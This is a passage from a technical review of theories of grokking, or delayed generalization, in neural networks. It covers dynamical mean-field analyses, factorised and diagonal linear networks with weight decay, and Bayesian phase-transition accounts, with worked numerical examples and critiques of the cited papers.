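Here u_i is the value neuron i would receive if the network had never trained on this example. The integral is the example's own past influence. At each time s, the example changed the weights of neuron j in proportion to the error signal g_j = (y − f)φ′(h_j), and the response function R_ij measures how much that change still affects neuron i at time t. A new example has no such influence, so the integral causes the gap between the two losses.

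When γ is small, expanding the test loss around the training loss gives

test loss − training loss ≈ (2αγ/m) Σ_ij ∫₀ᵗ R_ij(t, s) C_ij(t, s) ds

where C_ij(t, s) is the correlation between the error signal of neuron i at time t and that of neuron j at time s. The gap shrinks as data become more plentiful. It depends on α both directly and through R and C.

The formula is an expansion for abundant data, with an error of order γ². If the network fits every training example exactly at time t, its error signals are zero, so C_ij(t, s) and the predicted gap are also zero. A network that has memorized its data has almost no training error but a large test error, so its gap must come mostly from the higher-order terms that the formula omits. The full DMFT equations are not limited to abundant data, but they must be solved numerically and do not give a formula for the grokking time.

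With unlimited data, γ goes to zero, the memory term vanishes, and the equations reduce to the known ones for online learning, where every step uses new examples. The training and test losses are then equal at all times, so grokking cannot occur.

Learning may still begin slowly in this case. A random neuron's overlap with the teacher, A = w_i·w*/d, starts at about 1/√d. For small α and abundant data it grows as e^(3kt/2), so the initial wait increases with ln d. But both losses wait together. Bordelon and colleagues estimate that they begin to fall at

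t ≈ (2/(3k)) ln(1/(αA₀))

where A₀ is the initial overlap and the losses fall once A reaches about 1/α. In the exact two-neuron solution, however, the overlap has size 1/√(αk). If α is smaller than k, this is less than 1/α, and the losses should fall earlier than the estimate.

To test the full equations, Bordelon and colleagues trained networks with two hidden neurons on inputs with d = 3,500 and averaged the results over ten datasets. They used 15, 20 or 30 examples per dimension, or 52,500 to 105,000 in total, far fewer than d²/2 (about 6 million). DMFT predicted each neuron's overlap with the teacher well, but the online equations did not. At 15 examples per dimension, raising α from 10⁻⁷ to 0.1 opened a gap between the losses, as predicted. The paper also shows a run with a delay of several thousand epochs, at α = 0.5 and k = 0.05, but includes no DMFT curve for it.

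### When generalization comes before overfitting

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, also apply DMFT to two-layer networks without weight decay, but their networks generalize first and overfit much later. The student is f(x) = (1/m) Σ a_iσ(w_i·x), and gradient flow trains both the hidden weights w_i and the output weights a_i. The teacher depends on a single direction of the input, and the labels are noisy.

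If the output weights start at a size that does not depend on m, a wide network goes through three stages:

| Time | Output weights | Training and test error |
|---|---|---|
| of order 1 | of order 1 | fall together as the network learns the teacher's direction |
| between 1 and m | grow, but stay well below √m | training error falls slowly, test error changes little |
| of order m or later | reach order √m | training error goes to zero, test error rises |

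In the last stage, the hidden weights' overlap with the teacher's direction falls to about 1/√m. Montanari and Urbani call this feature unlearning. The best time to stop training is at the end of the first stage.

Overfitting comes late because fitting noise requires large output weights, which grow slowly. The other variables meanwhile settle almost as if the output weights were fixed. A theorem of Bartlett's shows that a network of this kind can fit noise of standard deviation τ only if its output weights have an average size of at least order τ√m. Wider networks therefore overfit later when the number of examples per weight, n/(md), is held constant.

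This picture comes from a calculation that replaces the network's errors with Gaussian processes of the same mean and covariance. Simulations of real networks supported the picture. Montanari and Urbani also prove, without the Gaussian approximation, that the gap between training and test error stays small as long as t is much less than m^(1/4). The proof covers a shorter time than the order-m timescale that DMFT predicts, but it confirms that wide networks overfit late.

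Large initial output weights, of order √m, do not produce grokking in this model either. The network quickly learns the best linear approximation to the teacher. Its training error then keeps falling while its test error stays constant, because the hidden weights move at right angles to the teacher's direction. If the network has not fitted the noise by the end of this phase, its output weights grow until it does, and the test error rises.

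The two DMFT studies differ in several assumptions:

| | Bordelon and colleagues | Montanari and Urbani |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | purely quadratic | has a linear part |
| Labels | exact | noisy |
| Trained weights | hidden layer only | both layers, with hidden weight vectors kept at length 1 |
| Number of neurons | fixed | goes to infinity after n and d, with n/(md) fixed |
| Gaussian approximation of the errors | no | yes |

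In the limit of many neurons, n/(md) stays fixed, so the number of examples per dimension grows with m and γ goes to zero. In the formula of Bordelon and colleagues, that alone would make the early gap vanish. A student can fit exact labels perfectly by finding the teacher, but it has to memorize the noise to fit noisy labels perfectly.

Unlearning can also happen without noise. In *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026) find that it can happen even when the network sees each example only once and has no training set to memorize. In their equations for wide networks, the hidden weights quickly align with the teacher, and the output weights then change slowly. The direction of this slow change determines whether the alignment grows or decays to zero. A stronger nonlinear term in the teacher favors unlearning, and larger initial output weights counteract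 it.

### Directions that the first steps cannot find

The network can find w* sooner if the teacher has a linear part, because the labels then correlate with w*·x and the first gradient steps already point partly toward w*. A purely quadratic teacher provides no such signal. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) analyze this case for two-layer networks in which only the hidden weights are trained. They call a direction hard if the inputs' component along it averages to zero given the label and the components along the teacher's other directions. They prove that after any fixed number of steps, the weights have essentially no overlap with a hard direction when n and d are large. Meanwhile, the network begins to overfit its training examples.

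The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, then develops an isolated negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector overlaps with the hard direction, but only with enough examples per dimension. Moving along this eigenvector lowers the training loss, so the network's small initial overlap with the hard direction grows and the network learns the feature.

For a single neuron learning the square of one projection, Montanari and Wang calculate a threshold of about 6 examples per dimension, or γ ≈ 0.17, which agreed well with simulations. The best known algorithms need only half an example per dimension. In a run with d = 5,000 and 17.5 examples per dimension, the training loss fell first while the test loss stayed near its initial value. The neuron then aligned with the teacher, and the gap between the losses closed. The delay is longer closer to the threshold, because the negative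 eigenvalue separates less clearly from the rest of the spectrum. Far above the threshold, the early overfitting is too small to notice.

These networks learn the feature without weight decay and without an unusually large output scale, so a hard target can cause overfitting before feature learning even when training is not especially lazy. The proofs describe the Hessian after a fixed number of steps, but escaping along its negative direction takes time that grows with ln d. Montanari and Wang connect the two with a heuristic argument, which their simulations support.

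## Exact timescales in factorised linear models

The two-layer network of Kumar and colleagues leaves lazy training late, but their theory gives no formula for when this happens. A linear predictor can pass through the same lazy and rich phases if each of its coefficients is a product of trainable weights. Its equations are simple enough that we can calculate how long each phase lasts.

### How a product sets its own speed

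Suppose a model multiplies its input by c = ab and the correct coefficient is S. For inputs of variance 1, gradient flow gives

da/dt = b(S − c), db/dt = a(S − c)

As Nam and colleagues point out, the difference C = a² − b² never changes. Combining the two equations then gives

dc/dt = √(C² + 4c²) (S − c)

The coefficient in a plain linear model would follow dc/dt = S − c, so the square root acts as a learning rate that depends on c. If |C| is much larger than S, the square root hardly changes and c approaches S exponentially, as in lazy training. If C is zero, the learning rate is 2|c|, which gives the S-shaped curve of rich training. In this case, with S = 1 and a starting value of 0.0001, c takes 4.6 time units to reach half its target and 2.2 to go from 10% to 90% of it.

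### Diagonal linear networks

The diagonal linear network of Nishiyama and Imaizumi represents each coefficient as w = ½(u² − v²). Every u and v starts at the same value s, so w starts at zero even if s is large. The task is regression with a linear teacher w*, and the most interesting case is a sparse teacher, which has few nonzero coefficients.

With unlimited data, the coordinates learn independently. In the time units that Nishiyama and Imaizumi use, each pair of weights follows

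du/dt = −½u(w − w* + λ), dv/dt = −½v(w* − w + λ)

In the product uv the error terms cancel, which leaves uv = s²e^(−λt). Since ½(u² + v²) = √(w² + u²v²), the coefficient itself obeys

dw/dt = −√(w² + s⁴e^(−2λt)) (w − w*) − λw

The square root is again a learning rate, but its constant part now decays. When s is large, the rate starts at about s², and w approaches w* as 1 − e^(−s²t). This lazy phase lasts a time of about 1/s². Weight decay then lowers the rate until the two terms under the root are comparable, at about

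t = 2 ln(s)/λ

From then on, each coefficient changes at a rate that depends on its own size. For s = 10 and λ = 0.01, the lazy phase takes about 0.01 time units and the rich phase begins after about 460, a ratio of 46,000. Lyu and colleagues' theorem on large initial weights gives the same timescale, apart from an extra factor of 2 that appears here because the weights shrink as e^(−λt/2).

In the rich phase, w moves to w* shrunk toward zero by λ, or to exactly zero if |w*| is below λ. A penalty on the sum of absolute coefficients has the same effect. With unlimited data, this shrinkage hardly matters because w already matches the teacher after the lazy phase, and a coefficient of 1 only moves to 0.99. The equation gives the time of the transition, but grokking requires a finite sample.

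### What a finite sample adds

With finite data, the coordinates interact through accidental correlations in the sample. DMFT summarises this interaction in an equation for one typical coefficient, in which the error w − w* is replaced by

g(t) = ξ(t) + (w − w*) − ∫₀ᵗ R(t, t′)(w(t′) − w*) dt′

The Gaussian noise ξ represents the effect of errors in the other coordinates on this one. Its variance is γ times the current training error. The integral represents the effect of the coefficient's own past errors, which influence it through the training examples. As in the DMFT for two-layer networks, the response function R and the training error have to be solved for together with w.

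When γ is above 1, the lazy phase leads to the interpolating solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, which spreads the signal over many coefficients. At γ = 2 and without label noise, the training error reaches zero while half the initial test error remains, as in ordinary linear regression started from zero. Near t = 2 ln(s)/λ, weight decay moves the network to a sparse solution, and the test error falls if the teacher is also sparse. When Nishiyama and Imaizumi divided time by ln s in their simulations, the transitions for different large values of s lined up. Kumar and colleagues had speculated that weight decay causes grokking by taking networks out of the lazy regime, and this is what happens in the diagonal network.

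As in the theorem of Lyu and colleagues, the transition is sharp relative to the wait before it, which grows as ln s. Once the data no longer support a coefficient, it decays at a rate of order λ, so at λ = 0.01 it takes about 100 time units to shrink by a factor of e. Some coefficients lie so close to the threshold between surviving and vanishing that the loss converges more slowly than any exponential.

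The proof of the DMFT equations covers a slightly altered network, which cuts off squared weights above some large bound. It holds over any fixed stretch of training as n and d grow, and does not require Gaussian inputs. The transition time comes from a heuristic use of singular perturbation theory, which simplifies an equation separately on each timescale and joins the solutions.

Boursier and colleagues saw the same sequence in a diagonal network in which each coefficient is a product uv, with λ = 0.0001. The weight norm began to fall at about t = 1/λ, or 10,000. By about t = 100,000, it had reached its minimum among interpolating solutions.

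### Better solutions and slower convergence

Without weight decay, the constant part of the learning rate never decays, so a network with large initial weights stays at its first interpolating solution. For γ above 1, Nishiyama and Imaizumi find that training converges to the interpolating solution that minimizes

s² Σ J(w_i/s²), with J(x) = x sinh⁻¹(x) − √(1 + x²) + 1

This is nearly proportional to the sum of squared coefficients when s is large, and to the sum of their absolute values when s is small. Smaller initial weights therefore give a lower final test error when the teacher is sparse, but they also make the loss converge more slowly, since its exponential rate increases with s. This trade-off appeared in simulations and on gene expression data with 100 examples and 200 inputs, although the measured rates on the real data differed from the predictions.

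The trade-off compares networks that approach different final solutions, so it doesn't imply that starting small takes longer than starting large and waiting for weight decay. With small s, the loss stays flat, and then the coefficients rise one after another. In the unlimited-data equation, each rise comes at a time of about 2 ln(1/s)/(|w*| − λ). For s = 0.01 and λ = 0.01, a coefficient of 1 rises after 9 time units and a coefficient of 0.1 after 102, both well before the 460 needed when s = 10. Boursier and colleagues remark that a much smaller initialization without weight decay would also reach their late solution, but only after longer training. Which route is faster depends on λ and on how closely the solution must match the sparsest one.

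### A weak feature among nuisances

Weight decay ends the wait in the diagonal network. Gning and Dohmatob analyze a factorised model that groks without it. The label y is +1 or −1. One input, the core feature, equals εy, so it determines the label exactly but is very small. The other d inputs are nuisances, independent standard Gaussian numbers unrelated to the label. The student is

f = uv·εy + z·w = θy + z·w, with θ = εuv

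where z is the vector of nuisance inputs and w now holds their weights. It trains on a squared loss. On a new example, yf has mean θ and standard deviation ‖w‖, so the test accuracy is

Φ(θ/‖w‖)

The student can raise its training accuracy by fitting chance correlations between the nuisances and the labels, but this increases ‖w‖ and does not improve its accuracy on new examples.

Let B be the covariance matrix of the nuisance inputs in the sample and a the vector of their average products with the labels. If u and v start equal, gradient flow gives

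dw/dt = (1 − θ)a − (B + λI)w

dθ/dt = 2ε(1 − θ − a·w)θ − 2λθ

When ε and λ are small, θ hardly moves at first, while the nuisance weights settle at (1 − θ)ŵ, where ŵ = (B + λI)⁻¹a is the ridge solution that uses nuisances alone. These states form a slow manifold, the set of states in which the fast variables have settled for a given value of the slow one. The set of critical points in Boursier and colleagues' analysis plays the same role, but the slow motion along it is driven by weight decay rather than by a weak core feature.

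On the slow manifold, 1 − θ − a·w equals q(1 − θ), where q = 1 − a·ŵ. Without weight decay, q is the fraction of the labels' squared length that the nuisances cannot fit, and for large samples it is close to 1 − γ. The core coefficient therefore grows logistically:

dθ/dt = 2εqθ(1 − θ) − 2λθ

### One run in numbers

Take γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01, a starting value θ₀ = 0.01 and no weight decay. Then q is about 0.1 and the logistic rate 2εq is 0.002. For large samples ‖ŵ‖² is close to γ/(1 − γ) = 9, so ‖w‖ = 3(1 − θ). A test accuracy of 95% requires θ/‖w‖ to reach 1.645, which happens at θ ≈ 0.83. The time needed is

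(1/0.002) × ln[(0.83 × 0.99)/(0.01 × 0.17)] ≈ 3,100

According to Gning and Dohmatob's formula for early training, a student whose initial nuisance weights have length 1 reaches 95% training accuracy within about five time units. Test accuracy is still 53% at time 1,500 and 69% at time 2,500, but exceeds 99.9% by time 3,500. Unlike the linear regression of Levi and colleagues, this model has a long plateau near chance.

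The product creates the plateau, but the wait is long because the inputs vary little along the core direction, as Levi and colleagues identified. A student with a single weight on the core feature would also be slow. Its θ would approach 1 at the constant rate ε²q, or 0.00001, and would take about 177,000 time units to reach 0.83 from the same start, with test accuracy rising gradually. The factorised coefficient is faster because uv grows large enough to compensate for the small input.

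Gning and Dohmatob prove that θ follows the logistic curve as n grows and ε goes to zero, with γ fixed below 1. In the example, the slowest nuisance direction settles at a rate of about 0.0026, barely faster than the core, so the fast and slow dynamics are not fully separated. The formula still predicted the time well in their runs with 400 examples and 360 nuisances. It also predicts that each tenfold reduction of θ₀ adds about 1,150 time units, and the measured times grew with ln(1/θ₀) at the predicted slope. Gradient descent with step size 0.5 gave nearly the same curves as gradient flow.

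### When weight decay prevents generalization

With weight decay, θ converges to 1 − λ/(εq), or to zero if this is negative. In the example, θ has to reach 0.83, so generalization fails if λ/(εq) exceeds about 0.17, which means λ above about 0.00017. In Gning and Dohmatob's run with λ = 0.001, the test accuracy never reached 95%. Weaker weight decay still delays generalization. At λ = 0.0001, the formula gives about 3,900 time units instead of 3,100.

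In ridge regression, stronger weight decay shortens the delay because it removes the random part of the weights. Here the data already determine every nuisance weight, so weight decay has no random part to remove. It instead holds back the core coefficient, which needs large weights because the core input is small. For θ to reach 1 with ε = 0.01, u and v must each grow to 10.

The conditions become stricter as γ approaches 1. With 400 examples and 395 nuisances, ‖ŵ‖ is about 8.9, and test accuracy at θ = 0.9 is only about 84%, compared with 99.9% in the example above. The core coefficient can be close to its final value long before the model generalizes. Reaching 95% test accuracy requires θ ≈ 0.94, so λ/(εq) must stay below about 0.06.

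If there are more nuisances than examples, the nuisances can fit the labels by themselves. Without weight decay, q is zero and θ stops growing once they fit the labels. Gning and Dohmatob conclude that with weight decay the core coefficient decays to zero and test accuracy ends at chance. This is correct for a fixed γ above 1 and a weak enough signal, but not when γ − 1 is smaller than ε. Weight decay also prevents the nuisances from fitting the labels perfectly and raises q to about λ/(γ − 1). Gning and Dohmatob's formula for the final θ then gives 1 − (γ − 1)/ε, which is positive when γ − 1 is below ε. In that narrow range, weight decay favors the core feature, and θ grows over a time of order 1/λ.

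The student receives the core feature as an input from the start, so the model describes how a network comes to rely on a useful feature but not how it finds one. Gning and Dohmatob name networks that must discover their features as the next case to study.

### Deep linear networks

Exact solutions also exist when the factors are vectors or matrices. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solve a linear network with one hidden neuron, f(x) = a(w·x). With equal learning rates, C = a² − ‖w‖² stays constant. If S is the length of the teacher's weight vector and φ the angle between w and that vector, the size μ = a‖w‖ follows

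dμ/dt = √(C² + 4μ²) (S cos φ − μ)

This is the earlier equation with a target that depends on the angle. If C is large and positive, w is short and turns toward the teacher quickly. If C is large and negative, w is long and turns slowly, so the network first fits what it can along its initial direction. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) extends the solution to networks with many hidden neurons. These networks' learning curves are S-shaped when the two layers are balanced and become exponential as the imbalance grows.

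These solutions assume that the training inputs vary equally in every direction. If new inputs do too and the labels are noiseless, the training and test losses are proportional, so the solved networks cannot grok. The link to grokking comes from an experiment by Kunin and colleagues on a nonlinear network, a transformer learning modular arithmetic, which grokked sooner when its initial weights made the earlier layers learn faster. They find that fast feature learning in linear networks requires balanced layers, so the linear solution alone would not have predicted the transformer result.

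Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026), in *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, derive explicit loss curves for factorised matrices and some higher-order tensors. One version of their target is closely related to modular addition, but the loss covers every entry of the table, so there are no unseen examples.

*Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) addresses the delay in deep linear classifiers with weight decay by comparing how fast the training loss falls with how fast weight decay simplifies the product of the L layers. If the classifier's margins grow at a constant rate, the training loss falls exponentially, so the time to reach a loss of ε grows only as log(1/ε). Weight decay favors a low-rank product because the smallest sum of squared weights that can produce a given product is proportional to the sum of its singular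 values, each raised to the power 2/L. Under an assumption about how flat the objective is near its limit, the objective's remaining excess over that limit falls only as a power of time.

Both rates depend on assumptions that Tan and colleagues state but do not derive. Constant margin growth is a strong assumption, since the decisive weight in the logistic regression of Beck and colleagues grows only logarithmically. The two assumptions also cannot both hold indefinitely, because margins can grow without bound only if the weights do, and the second assumption is that the product converges to a finite matrix. The fast rate can therefore apply only for a limited period.

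Another problem with the slow rate is that Tan and colleagues derive it for gradient flow on the product matrix rather than on the individual layers. In gradient flow on the product, the penalty pushes small singular values down hardest when there are more than two layers. When the layers themselves are trained, weight decay alone shrinks all singular values in the same proportion. Small ones disappear because the data also act on them more weakly, as in the diagonal network. In experiments with a nonlinear network on addition modulo 113, the effective rank fell late in training, around the time the test loss improved. This fits the qualitative picture but does not test the rates.

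### Should theory start with linear layers?

Nam and colleagues argue that it should, because the way layers control each other's speed may explain behaviour usually attributed to nonlinear activations or to special datasets. On grokking, they hold that the delay is a symptom of initial weights that are too large for the target. Their example is a network with one input and p hidden neurons, whose weights all start at +1 or −1:

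f(x) = (x/Z) Σ a_i b_i

Here Z is a constant that scales the output. If the coefficient θ = (1/Z) Σ a_i b_i starts at zero and its target is S, their equations reduce to

dθ/dt = (1/Z) √((p/Z)² + θ²) (S − θ)

Training is lazy when p/Z is much larger than S. Widening the network with Z = √p raises p/Z, and shrinking the target lowers S, so the same formula covers two standard ways of making a network lazy.

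They acknowledge that some phenomena may need nonlinear activations, but reply that researchers have not yet found the limits of linear layers. The diagonal network supports this reply, since it groks with linear predictions and a sparse teacher. Their own example supports it less. Its loss is averaged over the whole input distribution, so there is no training set to overfit and no gap between training and test error. The example explains why training becomes lazy, but their claim that laziness delays generalization relies on experiments with nonlinear networks.

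## Grokking as a phase transition in Bayesian networks

The theories discussed so far follow a network's weights through training. Rubin and colleagues instead describe equilibrium, the state a network reaches after training with noise for so long that its starting point no longer matters. At equilibrium, a small change in the amount of data, the noise or the width can make some neurons abruptly align with the teacher.

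### Free energy and condensing vapour

At temperature T, a physical system occupies a state of energy E with probability proportional to e^(−E/T). An order parameter Φ, such as density, takes the same value in many states. Adding up their probabilities gives a total proportional to e^(−F(Φ)/T), where the free energy F is the energy minus T times the entropy, and the entropy is the logarithm of the number of states. A density can therefore be likely because its energy is low or because many states share it.

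In a large system, F grows in proportion to the number of particles, so the system is nearly always found at the lowest minimum of F. With 1,000 particles, a difference in F of 0.01T per particle makes the density with the lower F about 22,000 times as likely as the other.

At 100 °C and normal pressure, the free energy of water has two equally low minima, one for liquid and one for steam, and the liquid is about 1,600 times as dense as the steam. A slight change in temperature lowers one minimum below the other, and the density jumps, which makes this a first-order transition. In a continuous transition, a single minimum moves gradually and the order parameter changes without a jump.

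If we compress vapour at a fixed temperature, the first droplets keep the pressure from rising, so the rest remains vapour. As the volume shrinks further, more vapour condenses at constant pressure until none is left. Very clean vapour can also stay uncondensed past the transition, because a droplet lowers the free energy only once it exceeds a certain size. Such a vapour is metastable, which means it is in a local minimum of the free energy, separated by a barrier from a lower minimum.

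### Why noisy training samples a posterior

Rubin and colleagues add random noise ξ to gradient flow with weight decay, which gives Langevin dynamics:

dθ/dt = −∇[L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²] + √2 σξ(t)

(They print 2σ as the noise factor, but the weight variance they state requires √2σ.) After a long time, the probability of finding the network at weights θ is proportional to

e^(−L(θ)/σ²) × e^(−λ‖θ‖²/(2σ²))

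If L is half the sum of squared errors, the first factor is the likelihood of the training labels under Gaussian label noise of variance σ². The second factor is a Gaussian prior with variance σ²/λ for each weight. By Bayes' rule, their product is the posterior, up to a constant. The loss corresponds to energy and σ² to temperature, so the tools of statistical physics apply.

### Neurons in a shared field

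The student is a two-layer network with N hidden neurons, f(x) = Σ a_i erf(w_i·x), and both layers train. The teacher has a linear and a cubic part:

y(x) = w*·x + ε[(w*·x)³ − 3w*·x]

Here w* has length 1 and the inputs are standard Gaussian. Subtracting 3w*·x makes the cubic part uncorrelated with the linear part. Under the prior, each output weight has variance σ_a²/N and each hidden weight has variance σ_w²/d, which requires a different weight decay in each layer.

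When N is large and the output weights are small, each neuron responds only to the average error of the whole network, much as each molecule in a simple theory of gases feels only the average density. This is the mean-field approximation. The posterior then splits into independent, identical distributions, one per neuron. The negative logarithm of such a distribution, which physicists call the action, is

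S(w) = d‖w‖²/(2σ_w²) − (σ_a²/2N)[Σ_μ t_μ erf(w·x_μ)]²

where t_μ is the network's average remaining error on example μ, divided by σ². The first term makes large weights unlikely. The second makes weights more likely if the neuron's output correlates with what the network still gets wrong.

The errors t_μ in turn depend on the neurons. The network's average prediction is a kernel regression whose kernel is σ_a² times the average of erf(w·x)erf(w·x′) over the neuron distribution. Unlike the NTK in lazy training, this kernel adapts to the task. Solving the theory means finding a neuron distribution whose kernel gives the same errors that produce that distribution.

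### What happens at u ≈ 30.2

To solve these equations, Rubin and colleagues replace the sum over training examples with an average over all possible inputs. The remaining error is then b times the linear function w*·x plus c times the cubic function in the bracket, and the action depends on a single order parameter, the overlap Φ = w·w*:

S(Φ)/d = Φ²/(2σ_w²) − (2u/π)(Φ²/D)(b − 2cΦ²/D)², with D = 1 + 2σ_w² + 2Φ²

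u = n²σ_a²/(σ⁴dN)

More data, less noise, larger output weights and a narrower network all raise u. Narrowing the network does so because each neuron then contributes more to the output. A negative c makes the last bracket grow with Φ. The erf function flattens for large inputs, which gives it a negative cubic part. A neuron aligned with a teacher whose ε is negative therefore helps fit both parts of the target.

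Rubin and colleagues set ε = −0.3 and find the transition at u ≈ 30.2. Their experiments use n = 3,000, d = 150, N = 700, σ_w² = 0.5 and σ_a² = 8/700, for which this value of u corresponds to σ² ≈ 0.18. The network has by then learned about 70% of the linear part, so b ≈ 0.295, and almost none of the cubic part, so c ≈ −0.3. The action becomes

S(Φ)/d = Φ² − (u/π) × Φ²/(1 + Φ²) × [0.295 + 0.3Φ²/(1 + Φ²)]²

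The function is zero at Φ = 0, rises to about 0.010 near Φ = 0.39 and returns to zero near Φ = 0.72. By symmetry, a third minimum lies near Φ = −0.72. Rubin and colleagues place the outer minima roughly at ±1. All three minima have equal depth, and the outer two appear far from the original one at Φ = 0, as in a first-order transition.

The threshold of 30.2 is specific to these settings, because u and ε alone are not enough to predict the transition. The linear error b also depends on nσ_a²/(σ²d), which is about 1.27 here. If we double both σ_a² and N, u stays at 30.2, but b falls to about 0.27 and the outer minima stay above zero.

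### Three phases

Below the threshold, each neuron's overlap with the teacher follows a Gaussian distribution centered on zero. The network still learns some features in this phase, because the distribution widens along the teacher's direction. Just before the transition, the variance of Φ is about six times its value under the prior. Rubin and colleagues call this Gaussian feature learning.

Past the threshold, a randomly chosen neuron may be near zero or near one of the outer minima. Specialised neurons reduce the network's error, which makes other neurons less likely to specialise, just as the first droplets relieve the pressure on the vapour. The share of specialised neurons adjusts so that the minima stay almost equally deep over a range of u. With still more data or less noise, the minimum at zero becomes negligible and all the neurons specialise.

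### Modular addition

The second model learns addition modulo a prime p with hidden units that compute (w·x)². Each input encodes the two numbers to be added, so a neuron has one set of weights for the first number and another for the second. Rubin and colleagues decompose both sets into waves of different frequencies. The symmetry of the addition table makes all nonzero frequencies equivalent, and the network's remaining error is a fraction b of the target.

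For one frequency, let q be the squared size of the neuron's wave, which is the same for both numbers at the minima. Apart from a factor p, the action is

q − ub²q² + (g/3)q³, with u = 2σ_a²p²/(Nσ⁴)

The first term comes from the usual Gaussian prior and the second from the benefit of reducing the error. The third is an extra penalty of strength g on the sixth power of the weights, which stops the weights from growing without limit.

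The nonzero minimum reaches zero when ub² = 2√(g/3). Before the transition b is almost 1, so the transition point is

u_c = 2√(g/3)

For p = 401, N = 1,000, σ_a² = 0.002/N and g = 0.0001, this gives σ² ≈ 0.236. Rubin and colleagues solved the equations numerically and found that the mixed phase starts at σ² ≈ 0.227, where the specialised state first becomes appreciably likely. In the mixed phase, ub² stays almost constant, so b falls in proportion to σ². At σ² = 0.175, where they put the end of the phase, b should be about 0.74, close to the 0.7 they report.

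That end point is doubtful, however. It depends on how much a specialised neuron reduces the error, and the paper's formula for this omits a factor of 4p² that appears in its action. With the factor restored, a tiny share of specialised neurons is enough to hold b at the required value, and at these settings the mixed phase continues down to σ² = 0. The start of the phase hardly changes, but it does depend on the artificial penalty, since u_c goes to zero with g.

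### Agreement with trained networks

Rubin and colleagues tested the polynomial model by training about 200 networks on 50 random datasets for 360,000 epochs at each setting. They also varied the width from one-eighth to twice the standard 700 neurons, scaling n in proportion to the width and d in proportion to its square root. The theory predicts the same transition at every size but becomes exact only for large networks.

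As the networks grew, the change near σ² = 0.18 became sharper. At smaller σ², the cubic part of the output began to approach the teacher's. Before the transition, the measured distribution of Φ agreed well with the predicted action, including for increasingly rare values of Φ in larger networks. Agreement was worse close to the transition, where the cubic output is small and finite-size effects are large. Rubin and colleagues derive the action only up to the transition and extend it slightly beyond with a heuristic argument.

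The networks began to learn the cubic part from 3,000 examples. A kernel method with the features of an infinitely wide network would need about 500,000, for the same reason that it needs on the order of d² examples for a quadratic teacher. The finite network learns the teacher's direction from the linear part and reuses that direction for the cubic part. Rubin and colleagues conjecture that the number of examples it needs therefore grows as d rather than d³.

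### An equilibrium theory without training time

The transition occurs across networks trained to equilibrium at different values of n, σ² or N, whereas grokking happens within a single run with all three fixed. Another difficulty is that averaging over all possible inputs makes the training and test errors identical. In the modular model, the training set is the whole addition table, so there are no unseen examples even before any approximation. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation "washes out" the generalization side of grokking.

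They replied with an experiment on a finite training set, in which they trained 50 networks at each of three widths for 7 million epochs, with n = 600, d = 150, ε = −1.2 and σ² = 0.05. At N = 2,800 the distribution of Φ had one minimum. At N = 1,400 it had two more, which were deeper at N = 700. Solving the continuum equations for these settings puts the transition near N = 2,500, which fits the measurements even though the training set is small.

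The networks with 700 neurons also generalized late. Their test loss stayed flat or rose slightly for a long time, then fell sharply. They kept improving on the cubic part of the test data after progress on the training data had slowed.

The experiment shows that delayed generalization and the equilibrium transition can occur in the same networks, but not that crossing between minima caused the delay. The two-layer network of Kumar and colleagues also generalizes late, and it is trained with plain gradient descent, which has no noise to carry neurons over a barrier.

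Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, make the missing link an explicit hypothesis. Their network compresses six features into two dimensions, where it arranges them as the corners of a polygon. For n examples, the free energy of an arrangement is roughly

n × loss + ℓ log n

where the local learning coefficient ℓ measures the complexity of the solution. A pentagon has a loss of 0.069 and ℓ = 7, while a hexagon has a loss of 0.048 and ℓ = 8.5. The posterior therefore prefers the pentagon when data are scarce and the hexagon when they are plentiful.

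Ordinary training also moved from simple arrangements with high loss to complex ones with low loss. Chen and colleagues propose that each such change during training has an underlying Bayesian transition that occurs as sample size grows. Their results support this for the toy network, but its training and test losses drop together, and the hypothesis does not predict how long training takes to reach each change.

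### How long a barrier would hold

If noise has to carry a system over a barrier, the average waiting time follows the Kramers–Arrhenius law:

τ ≈ τ₀ e^(ΔF/T)

For a single neuron, ΔF/T is the height of the barrier in the action. At the transition with ε = −0.3, the height is 0.010d. This is only 1.5 at d = 150, which lengthens the wait to cross it by a factor of about 4.5. At d = 1,500 the factor would be about 3 million. With ε = −1.2, as in the finite-data experiment, the height at the transition is about 0.05d, which gives a factor of about 1,800 at d = 150. These estimates assume that b and c stay fixed while the neuron crosses, although both change during training. Rubin and colleagues do not derive a waiting time.

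Escape over a barrier is also random, so identical neurons in identical conditions would cross at widely different times. In a wide network, the share of specialised neurons should then grow gradually over a time of order τ. Each crossing reduces the error that drives the remaining neurons to specialise. A barrier in the single-neuron action therefore explains a long delay more easily than a sudden drop in test loss.

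Physicists had studied such metastable states in two-layer networks long before grokking was named. In *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, the transition to specialised neurons is continuous for two hidden neurons and first-order for three or more. With a large number K of hidden neurons, a specialised state can exist once the number of examples is of order dK, but the unspecialised state remains metastable up to 4πdK²/β examples, where β is the inverse temperature of training. *The committee machine* (2018) also finds a continuous specialisation transition for two hidden neurons with Gaussian weights, at about two examples per input dimension. For binary weights, it finds a first-order transition to perfect generalisation, which leaves a gap between the best generalisation possible from the data and what the paper's fast algorithm achieves.

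Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, tested how long practical algorithms take to find the specialised state in wider networks, with N proportional to d and n proportional to d². For Gaussian weights, the training time of Adam and of a standard posterior sampler appeared to grow exponentially with d. For binary weights, another sampler got stuck in a worse state. The exponential growth is an empirical finding, and the evidence for it was inconclusive for some choices of output weights. In *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025), a network with two hidden layers got stuck with only its first layer specialised.

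The most direct attempt to connect a barrier with grokking comes from Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*. They use a linear network with three layers, in which a feature of strength S and learned size c contributes

½(S − c)² + (3λ/2)c^(2/3)

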